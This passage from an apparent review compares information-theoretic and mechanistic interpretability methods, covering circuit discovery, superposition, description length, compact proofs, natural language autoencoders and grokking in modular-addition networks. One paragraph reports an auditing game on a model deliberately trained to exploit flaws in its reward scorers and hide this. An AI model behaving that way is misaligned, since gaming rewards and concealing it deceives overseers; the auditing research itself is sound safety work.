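They tested the method mainly on GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task that Wang and colleagues had studied and Greater-Than, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 41. They compared it with three kinds of earlier method. ACDC removes connections one at a time, working back from the output. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once, and subnetwork probing learns which components to switch off.

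| Test | Indirect objects | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering the heads in the published circuit | better than earlier methods | worse than ACDC |
| Reproducing the behaviour with few heads | better than earlier methods | worse than ACDC |
| Reproducing the behaviour with many heads | worse above 90 heads | similar to ACDC above 70 heads |
| Reproducing the behaviour with few connections | better than ACDC and attribution patching | better than ACDC and attribution patching |

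Bian and colleagues suggest that Greater-Than is harder for the method because many answers are correct. An advantage over patching is that the search does not need a corrupted prompt for every clean one, although they still used corrupted prompts to evaluate the finished circuits.

### Observed information and the effect of noise

IBCircuit starts from mutual information, but its main training term measures the effect of disturbing the network. That term, D(y‖y_C), compares the model's predictions without and with added noise, much like the KL divergence other researchers calculate after removing a component.

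The bound that links this term to I(C;Y) is also uninformative. Its right-hand side is never positive and mutual information is never negative, so the inequality holds for any set of components, however useless. Adding the entropy of the output over all prompts to the right-hand side would give the usual, tighter bound. That entropy is constant, so adding it would not change training, and the method can find good circuits whether or not the bound is informative.

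Disturbing a network can reveal which neurons it uses when observing it cannot. Suppose neurons t₁ and t₂ in a small network both copy the first input bit, but the output depends only on t₁. Each neuron carries 1 bit of information about the output. Because the two always have the same value, no measurement of their activations, including any decomposition into redundancy and synergy, can show which one the output depends on. Replacing t₂ with noise leaves the output unchanged, so training can push its λ to 0, while replacing t₁ with noise makes the output random, so t₁ stays in the circuit.

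The components IBCircuit selects still depend on the choice of noise. If a head gives the same output on every prompt, its noise has that output as its mean and has no variance, so replacing the head's output with noise changes nothing and IBCircuit will leave the head out. But the model might fail if a researcher set the head's output to zero.

Bian and colleagues also trained versions of IBCircuit with only one of the two terms. On the indirect-object task, the recovered circuit was slightly worse without the term that limits information and far worse without the term that compares outputs.

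## Can information theory judge or improve mechanistic explanations?

IBCircuit finds a circuit by penalising each component for the information it lets through. Researchers have also used information theory to count the features in a layer, choose between sets of features, and score explanations.

### Superposition as a code

In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) calculated how many features a layer in superposition could represent with the best possible code.

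Let s be the fraction of inputs on which a feature is 0, and let b be the number of bits in its value when it is active. A message about the feature has two parts. Whether it is active takes h(s) bits on average, where h(s) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability s. Its value takes b bits, but only on a fraction 1 − s of inputs. If one neuron can carry b bits, each feature needs

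R = 1 − s + h(s)/b

neurons. With 16-bit values, a feature that is always active needs a whole neuron, one that is active on 10% of inputs needs 0.13 of a neuron, and one that is active on 1% needs 0.015. When b is large, R is close to 1 − s.

Marshall and Kirchner compared this formula with data from the toy models of Elhage, Hume and colleagues. It predicted the overall trend well, but not the "sticky" ranges of sparsity where the toy model settled on a robust arrangement that used its neurons less efficiently.

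The formula counts bits but doesn't measure how hard the code is to decode. Marshall and Kirchner show that for some tasks, almost no optimal code has an efficient decoder. A network that compressed its features perfectly could therefore be very difficult to interpret.

They also considered dropout, a training method that randomly switches off a fraction D of a layer's neurons. A code without redundancy loses that fraction of its capacity at every layer, so after N layers its capacity is multiplied by (1 − D)^N. A redundant code can correct errors between layers, so its capacity is multiplied by 1 − D only once. With half the neurons off in each of four layers, the code without redundancy keeps 6% of its capacity and the redundant code keeps 50%. Dropout should therefore push networks to spread each feature over several neurons. In their image networks, more dropout concentrated the activations'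 variance in fewer directions, as a redundant code would.

### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a way to measure superposition in trained networks, where nobody knows the true features. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. With entropy in nats, the number of effective features is

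F = e^H(p),

and superposition is ψ = F/N for a layer of N neurons. Four features with equal shares give F = 4, so two neurons would have ψ = 2. If one feature has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, F is only 2.6.

F is not literally the smallest number of neurons that could hold the features without interference, although Bereska and colleagues interpret it that way. In the second example, the four features need four neurons to have perpendicular directions, however weak three of them are. As with matrix entropy, pᵢ is a share of a total, not the probability of an event. If the features' shares stay equal, F does not change with how often the features are active, whereas Marshall and Kirchner's formula depends mainly on this. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F for comparisons and not as an absolute count.

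F did well as a relative measure in toy models. In 100 models that represented 20 features with five neurons, estimates of F from sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated directly from the weights. In networks trained on arithmetic, F dropped sharply during grokking, when a network that has long since memorised its training data suddenly generalises.

Other predictions turned out differently:

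| Setting | Expectation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Redundant coding might raise F | F fell by up to 50% |
| Transformers that sort or reverse sequences, squeezed into fewer dimensions | ψ would rise above 1 | ψ rose to about 1, then performance collapsed |
| Training on adversarial examples | F would fall | F rose on simple tasks and fell on harder ones |

The dropout result makes sense if copies of one feature take up room that other features could have used. Each neuron can then respond to several features even though the layer represents fewer features in total. In the second case, the likely reason is that sorting and reversing use most features on every input, so there is little sparsity to exploit.

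Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. Elhage, Hume and colleagues suggested that interference between features makes networks vulnerable to them. If so, training against such examples should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that this training increased the number of effective features by up to 100% in networks that distinguished two classes, but cut it by up to 60% in networks that distinguished ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.99 between superposition and vulnerability in toy models. The results are compatible because the toy experiment varied how sparse the features were, while Bereska and colleagues varied the training. Together, they suggest that superposition is only one of several things that affect robustness.

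The measure also depends on the quality of the autoencoder. With a weak sparsity penalty, F kept growing as the dictionary grew. For one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, the paper reports 5,600 effective features in one place and 10,000 in another.

### Explanations as messages

Description length can also help choose the autoencoder. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) imagine sending a layer's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the feature activations for each input, plus a single copy of the decoder that turns them back into approximate layer activations. With enough data, the decoder's share of the description length becomes negligible, so they mostly ignore it. They set a limit on the remaining error, which is not included in the message, and look for the shortest message within that limit.

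If L₀ features are active on average, out of a dictionary of D, and each active value takes B bits, the length per input is at most about

L₀(B + log₂ D).

The log₂ D term is the number of bits needed to identify which feature is active. Ordinary sparse autoencoders are trained to keep L₀ low, but a lower L₀ usually requires a larger dictionary to reach the same error, so identifying each active feature takes more bits.

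Ayonrinde and colleagues compare an existing sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 with two extremes. The autoencoder has 65 active features out of 25,000, and at 7 bits per value its message takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. The other extreme is a dictionary with one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that exactly one feature is active. They report 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but they multiply the bits for the feature's value by the bits that identify the feature. Their formula adds the two, which gives about 2,006 bits. The autoencoder still has the shortest message, though by a much smaller margin, and it is the only one of the three that loses information.

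A small example shows why the sparsest description may not be the shortest. Suppose properties A and B are each present in 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one feature for each, or it can have three features: "A only", "B only" and "both". The reconstruction is equally good either way. Coding each feature separately gives:

| Inputs with both properties | Dictionary | Average active features | Bits per input |
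|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | A, B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% | A only, B only, both | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% | A, B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8% | A only, B only, both | 0.12 | 0.69 |

The three-feature dictionary is always sparser, but it gives a shorter description only when A and B often occur together. Minimising description length would therefore allow a "red car" feature if most red things were cars, whereas maximising sparsity would favour one regardless.

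Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on MNIST by comparing autoencoders of different widths with the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with many active features learned small fragments of digits. Very wide dictionaries with few active features learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is appealing, but the judgement that strokes are the meaningful parts of a digit came from looking at them, and nobody has a similar intuition about most activations in a language model.

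Entropy can also be part of training. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) restricts each feature to 0 or 1 and penalises the entropy of the features over a batch of inputs. An ordinary sparsity penalty is computed on one input at a time, so it can leave some features active on almost every input. The binary autoencoder avoided such features and, as judged by a language model, produced more interpretable ones than the methods it was compared with.

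### What survives compression

A fixed error limit does not determine which parts of a reconstruction are distorted. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same sparsity but preserve different information for linear probes. In the simplest case, one reconstruction distorts the first of two coordinates and the other distorts the second by the same amount. A probe that reads one coordinate works better on the reconstruction that distorts the other.

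Deshpande therefore added a term to the training loss that compares the predictions of linear probes fitted to the original activations with those of probes fitted to the reconstruction. In one layer of GPT-2 small, this reduced the disagreement between the two sets of probes by 10.6 to 11.4% in three training runs, without increasing the reconstruction error.

The benefit did not extend to every use of an autoencoder. When the reconstruction replaced the original activations in GPT-2, the new autoencoders did worse than ordinary ones on the indirect-object task. In a Pythia model, probes that could use only a few sparse features did no better than before. The rest of the network has fixed weights, so it cannot adapt to a changed format as a probe can. Researchers seeking the best compression therefore also need to specify what will use the result, such as a probe or the rest of the network.

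### Proofs as a test of understanding

The reader of a mechanistic explanation could be a program that checks a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations to prove that small transformers are accurate. It measures the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it, rather than in bits. A good explanation should give a short proof with a tight bound, meaning that the guaranteed accuracy is close to the true accuracy. The trade-off between length and tightness is similar to the one in a two-part code.

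Gross and colleagues trained 151 models, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found the same mechanism in all of them. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to.

One can ignore this and construct a proof by running the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives an exact guarantee, but the proof is extremely long and provides no understanding. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes a similar objection to earlier work that explained an MLP by listing its behaviour on every input.

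A shorter proof, called the cubic proof, uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right on every simpler input that contains only the largest number, the last number and at most one other number from the original input, it is also right on the original. The proof therefore has to check combinations of three numbers instead of four, so its length grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It can assume the worst-case order for each combination because position hardly matters.

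Still shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. They replace the full table of attention scores with a simple approximation and assume that everything left over takes the values that would do the most damage. These are the average results:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
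| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a trick for combining error terms | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The next step shortens the proof by a further factor of only 16 and loses another 25 points.

Gross and colleagues found that the bound was tighter in models where the simple approximation was closer to the real attention scores, even when the proofs were equally long. This makes the bound a test of the explanation. A wrong explanation leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one, because the proof still has to account for whatever the explanation leaves out.

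A weak guarantee does not always mean that the explanation is wrong. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the errors were small in practice. But the proof had to assume that they combined in the worst possible way, so its bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that networks often contain noise that does not accumulate, and that there is no short explanation for why it doesn't. Estimating the typical error instead of the worst one could avoid this problem, but it would give up the certainty of a proof.

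According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), later work obtained useful bounds for models trained on modular addition and related operations, and more detailed explanations again gave better bounds. The main obstacle for larger models is that researchers have written these proofs by hand. The paper argues that crosscoders, a kind of sparse autoencoder whose features are shared across layers, are easier to use in proofs than ordinary sparse autoencoders.

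### Translating activations into text

Natural language autoencoders also compress activations, but the compressed form is ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of a language model. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector T from the original model and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a vector T̂. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

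1 − (average ‖T − T̂‖²) / (average ‖T − T̄‖²),

where T̄ is the average activation vector. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Training has two stages:

1. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, writes summaries of many text fragments. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations at the end of each fragment, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
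2. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to use them better. A KL penalty helps to keep the descriptions readable.

The first stage typically explains 30 to 40% of the variance, and the second raises this to 60 to 80%. The descriptions also became more informative on tests with known answers, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

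Researchers can test a description by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors to the model's activations changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

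The most practical test was an auditing game, in which an AI agent had to discover the motive behind a model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the model's training data, agents using the paper's method succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, while agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. When agents could search the pre-training documents, which described the flaws, searching worked well by itself and the method added nothing.

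In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user early on as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

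The descriptions also contain many false statements. In the couplet example, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved.

Training rewards only the reconstruction, so the verbaliser's descriptions can be wrong. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "mouse" for activations about rabbits and "rabbit" for activations about mice. If the reconstructor learned the same swap, it would still recover every vector perfectly. The swap would not change the mutual information between descriptions and activations either, because it is an invertible relabelling.

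Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the useful information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words. The first stage of training probably helps prevent such a code, since some early runs without it ended up producing garbled text that still improved reconstruction.

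A false detail can also survive simply because the reconstructor ignores it, or because it is close enough to the truth to help. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a famous chronicle that the text did not mention, but the name still indicated the right subject. On average, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. Claims were more often right when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens.

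Researchers can check the verbaliser's claims about the prompt by reading the prompt, but they need other evidence, such as an intervention, to check claims about what the model is planning or suspects. The verbaliser is itself a language model and may infer things that the activation does not contain. Even a true description covers only the activation at one layer and position, and does not explain how the model computes anything.

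### Is a shorter explanation a better one?

In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask how researchers should choose between rival mechanistic explanations. Their motivating case is a pair of studies that explained the same model with incompatible mechanisms, both of which seemed valid. Drawing on the philosophy of science, they list qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. One is simplicity, which they divide into three measures:

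- Parsimony is the number of things the explanation refers to.
- Conciseness is its description length in bits.
- Complexity is the length of the shortest program that could generate it.

Sparsity is a kind of parsimony, so replacing it with description length means switching measures. The example with properties A and B shows that parsimony and description length can give different results.

Besides being concise, a good explanation should be accurate, make predictions that could fail, apply to cases it was not designed for and connect different observations. It should also be hard to vary, meaning that small edits make it less accurate or more complex. These qualities can conflict, since a more accurate explanation often has to be longer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuits poorly for connecting observations, because researchers usually study each circuit separately. They consider compact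 proofs promising because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity, but note that nobody knows how to apply it to much larger models.

In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, since both depend on finding regularities. They add that compression is not enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which means that an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which means that its intermediate steps match the model's activations.

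A short explanation can have the first kind of faithfulness without the second. In the two-bit network, one neuron holds the second bit and the other holds the exclusive-or. The false account, that the exclusive-or neuron passes on the first bit, is shorter than the true one, so a preference for brevity would select it even though the earlier swap test ruled it out. Conciseness is useful for choosing among explanations that have passed such tests, but it cannot replace the tests.

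## What does each approach explain about the same network?

Researchers have used both approaches to study small networks that learn modular addition, so we can compare the explanations. The task is to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, p is 12 and 10 + 3 = 1.

Networks trained on this task often show grokking, in which accuracy on new examples suddenly rises to nearly 100% thousands of epochs after the network has memorised the training examples.

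*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how one such network adds. The network was a transformer with one block, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for p = 113. It memorised these pairs early and generalised after about 10,000 epochs.

### The trigonometric algorithm

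The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then works in three steps:

1. The embedding matrix turns a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these to get the cosine and sine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output matrices compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 only if c is the correct sum.

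With a single frequency, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network adds up cosines at five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which all equal 1 at the right answer but partly cancel at wrong ones.

The weights fit this account closely. The embedding matrix has sizeable components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies. The map from MLP neurons to output scores needs only ten directions, one sine and one cosine for each of the five frequencies. The formula for each direction explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations along that direction.

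Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the computation:

| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | falls by 70% |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | falls by 50% |
| Remove those ten directions | rises from almost 0 to 5.27 |

Random guessing would give a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. The rest of its computation slightly harms its answers.

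### Measures that move before test accuracy does

The researchers knew the five frequencies, so they could follow the algorithm through training with two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when the output scores contain only those frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed from the scores, so it stays low while the network relies on memorised answers.

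| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The network therefore builds the algorithm gradually, long before its test accuracy jumps. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, because the trigonometric circuit needs smaller weights than the memorised answers. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also divides the network into memorising and generalising circuits, and assumes that no other kind matters for the loss on this task.

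These measures explain a training run only after it has finished, because researchers read the five frequencies from the final network. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will happen, that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that the measures apply only to small networks on this task.

Researchers must also know which patterns to look for. Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves and suits addition. In networks that learn modular multiplication, the same transform finds nearly all frequencies at once, which suggested that these networks use a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a transform suited to multiplication gives a simple pattern for these networks too.

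The multiplication network adds logarithms. For example, with p = 7, dividing 3² by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, and dividing 3³ by 7 leaves 6. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which leaves 5, the same remainder as 2 × 6.

### Synergy during grokking

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, wanted a measure that does not depend on knowing the algorithm. They trained a fully connected network with 250 hidden neurons to add modulo 97. They then merged neurons with similar activations into ten groups and calculated the O-information of every combination of groups. For n groups T₁ to Tₙ, with T₋ⱼ for all the groups except Tⱼ, it is

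Ω = (n − 2)H(T₁,…,Tₙ) + Σ [H(Tⱼ) − H(T₋ⱼ)].

Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. For two coin flips and their exclusive-or, Ω = 2 + 3(1 − 2) = −1. For three copies of one flip, Ω = 1 + 3(1 − 1) = 1. The lowest value among all combinations served as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy.

With strong weight decay, redundancy was high at first, then fell rapidly as synergy rose. Synergy later declined while test accuracy rose. Clauw and colleagues think the network learned simple features, combined them into a sub-network that generalised, and then dropped unnecessary connections. With weaker weight decay, synergy rose, collapsed and rose again before the network generalised.

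Runs that later grokked had an early peak in synergy, and runs that never grokked did not sustain one. If this holds up, synergy could give advance warning of grokking, which restricted loss cannot. But the comparison covers only seven settings of weight decay and starting weights, and Clauw and colleagues say it needs statistical tests and more varied models.

One experiment tested whether synergy matters causally by training only the most synergistic groups of neurons, with every other neuron set to zero. With strong weight decay, this sub-network generalised in fewer epochs than the full network. However, the remaining neurons did not do much worse on their own, so the experiment gives little evidence that synergy identified the important neurons.

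The estimator is another weakness. It rescales each variable to a normal distribution and calculates entropy from the correlations between pairs of variables. It can detect the synergy between two independent numbers and their sum, but would miss it in an exclusive-or, where every pair is uncorrelated.

### Complexity that rises and falls

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured how far they could compress a network's weights during training. For addition they used a transformer of the same size as the one Nanda and colleagues studied, also with p = 113. Compressing the weights directly shows almost no change, because random digits left over from the start of training take up most of the file. The researchers therefore removed details that the network did not need:

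1. Replace each weight matrix with a simpler one that has fewer independent directions, if this saves space.
2. Round the numbers.
3. Reject the result if the training loss has changed by more than a set tolerance.
4. Compress what remains with bzip2, an ordinary file-compression program.
5. Try other settings for the first two steps and keep the smallest file.

The size of the smallest file is an upper limit on the network's complexity. For addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, this size rose while the network memorised and fell as it generalised. Without regularisation, complexity stayed high and the network never generalised. The main results allow the loss to change by up to 1, which is large for a network whose loss is almost 0, but the curves kept their shape at other tolerances.

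The result depends more on the compression method. Rounding the weights without simplifying the matrices made the estimates about twice as large and removed their rise and fall for addition and subtraction in networks trained with ordinary weight decay. A flat curve may therefore mean only that the compressor missed a pattern.

The connection to generalisation is also weaker than it appears from the curves. With n training examples and complexity K, the guarantee limits test error to the training error plus roughly √(K/2n). The addition network trained on about 2,550 examples, so this limit is below 100% only if K is below about 5,100 bits, or less than 0.03 bits for each of the network's more than 200,000 weights. None of the trained networks had low enough complexity for the guarantee to be informative.

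We can now compare the three accounts:

| | Trigonometric algorithm | Synergy | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | which internal changes harm the answers | whether a run will grok, in a few settings | that a network which generalises will compress further than one which memorises |
| What researchers need beforehand | the finished network and a suitable transform | activations and a way to group neurons | weights, training data and a tolerance |
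| What it misses | when the network will generalise | what each group computes | which algorithm the network uses |

### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that networks can learn modular addition in more than one way. The paper calls the trigonometric algorithm the clock because the algorithm adds angles. A network whose attention gave every position the same fixed weight appeared to use a different algorithm, called the pizza.

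The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between a and b on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. For one frequency, the scores for an answer c are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the pizza formula is close to 0 when a and b are almost opposite. On a 12-hour clock, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the algorithm cannot use the midpoint to distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Trained networks reduce this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

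With p = 59, the researchers isolated one circle in the fixed-attention network and found that the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, while the clock formula explained 75%. With one circle, the network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed at particular differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while a network with ordinary attention reached 100%.

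Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) question whether trained networks ever use the clock. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they re-examined two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking at the inputs to MLP neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in these inputs, and the points formed the disc of midpoints that the pizza algorithm predicts. They conclude that the ideal clock does not occur naturally. A network that received the two numbers' vectors side by side, instead of added together, kept the two angles separate, in a shape called a torus.

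### Can mutual information tell them apart?

We can calculate the mutual information for ideal versions of these layers. Let X be a pair of numbers, with all 3,481 pairs for p = 59 equally likely, and let Y be their sum. For one frequency, the values in bits are:

| Layer | Pairs with the same activations | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, after adding the angles | all pairs with the same sum | 5.88 | 5.88 |
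| Pizza disc | (a, b) and (b, a) | 10.78 | 5.88 |
| Torus | none | 11.77 | 5.88 |

In this ideal case, I(X;T) does distinguish the layers. Its values for the disc and the torus differ by just under 1 bit, because the torus records which number came first. But the comparison is sensitive to small imperfections in a trained network. If these gave every pair slightly different activations in a clock network, its I(X;T) would rise to 11.77 bits, above the value for the pizza.

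As with the copied and scrambled bits, mutual information depends on which inputs a deterministic layer distinguishes, not on where the activations lie or how the next layer uses them.

If we shuffled the 59 points on the clock's circle, I(X;T) and I(T;Y) would both still be 5.88 bits. But with the original output matrix, the network would give the wrong answer for every sum whose point had moved.

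Mutual information can still rule out a mechanism. If a layer contains only the sum, later layers that depend on that layer alone cannot make their confidence vary with a − b, as the pizza algorithm does. A researcher could also measure the mutual information between a − b and the score of the right answer. For one circle, this would be 0 for an ideal clock algorithm and well above 0 for the pizza algorithm. But a researcher would only think to measure a − b if they already suspected something like the pizza algorithm.

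### Comparing networks by the information they share

Three participants in a short research sprint tried to define when two networks do the same thing internally. Their idea was that similar algorithms should pass through similar intermediate states. For a layer T from one network and a layer T′ from another, they calculated

I(T;T′) / H(T,T′),

which is 1 if each layer determines the other. The similarity of two networks was the average of this ratio over all pairs of layers.

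They trained networks on sequences of five bits. One group had to return the first bit, and the other had to return a fixed bit chosen at random for each sequence. The team expected networks in the random group to resemble one another more, because they could only memorise, whereas there are several ways to copy a bit. The final layers of the random group shared slightly more information, but the graphs were too messy for a clear conclusion.

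The participants doubted both the idea and their test of it. Their thresholds were arbitrary, and they had not worked out what different results would mean. They also noticed that a network can score higher when compared with another network than with itself. For example, if three layers hold 5, 5 and 1 bits about the input, the network scores 0.64 with itself but 0.73 with a network that holds 5 bits in each of its three layers.

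The main problem is that any two layers that distinguish all the inputs score 1, even if one copies the bits and the other scrambles them. Choosing better thresholds would not fix this.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use a different method to test whether two networks share an algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing components that do not affect the behaviour, and measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. If a network's variants resemble it no more than the second network does, the two networks probably share an algorithm. The score is 0 if variants are always closer to their original than the other network is, and 1 if they are closer only half the time, as expected by chance.

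Sun and Toneva tested the method on a task with known answers. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each algorithm. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted its elements. Scores were high for networks with the same algorithm, while the average score was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

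The method can detect differences in the arrangement of activations that mutual information ignores. However, to apply it to the indirect-object task in language models, Sun and Toneva needed circuits that other researchers had already found, so that they knew which components they could safely change.

### Can we understand a network through its parts?

Conklin and colleagues, who measured compression in language models, argue that large distributed systems are hard to understand from their parts alone. They prefer to describe learning across a whole model, which they think connects interpretability to existing theories of learning and compression. Clauw and colleagues also want the field to study how components interact instead of breaking networks into isolated parts.

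The grokking experiments partly support the case for information theory. DeMoss and colleagues could apply one measure to all four arithmetic operations without knowing how the networks performed any of them. Mechanistic researchers needed a new transform for multiplication, and language models perform many tasks for which nobody knows the right transform.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, defend the study of mechanisms, arguing that an account of how organised parts produce a behaviour shows how to change that behaviour. They reject the charge of reductionism because a mechanism can be described at several levels and the smallest parts are not necessarily the most important.

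The addition network identifies the answer reliably only by combining the cosines of its five frequencies, so the mechanistic explanation is as much about how the frequencies interact as about each one. It also lets us predict what will happen if we remove one frequency, which measurements of synergy or complexity do not.

Information measures, as well as mechanisms, can help predict the effects of a change. DeMoss and colleagues designed a penalty to reduce complexity, and networks trained with it generalised and compressed further than those trained with weight decay alone. An information measure can suggest how to change training, even if it does not show which component to edit.

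### Different levels, and a real disagreement

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can explain an information-processing system. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies them to language models, and they also fit the addition network:

| Level | What it describes | In the addition network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | the problem the system solves | adding modulo 113 |
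| Algorithmic | the representations and steps it uses | adding angles on circles |
| Implementational | the parts that carry out the steps | attention heads and groups of neurons |

The information bottleneck belongs mainly at the computational level, since it defines what information an ideal representation would keep to predict a given target. Mechanistic interpretability works mainly at the algorithmic and implementation levels. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also places methods for explaining models' behaviour at these two levels. The division is not strict, because the information in a particular layer limits which algorithms the network can be using, and a description length measures one particular set of weights.

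The dispute about clocks and pizzas is also partly about levels. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and together the sets identify the correct one. Two networks can therefore share an algorithm at this level and still differ in how they combine the angles.

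The approaches compete when they claim to identify the cause of grokking. Clauw and colleagues attribute it to synergy between neurons, DeMoss and colleagues to a transition in complexity, and Nanda and colleagues to a circuit that grows gradually and replaces the memorised answers. The circuit could explain the fall in complexity, because a map that needs only ten directions is easy to compress.

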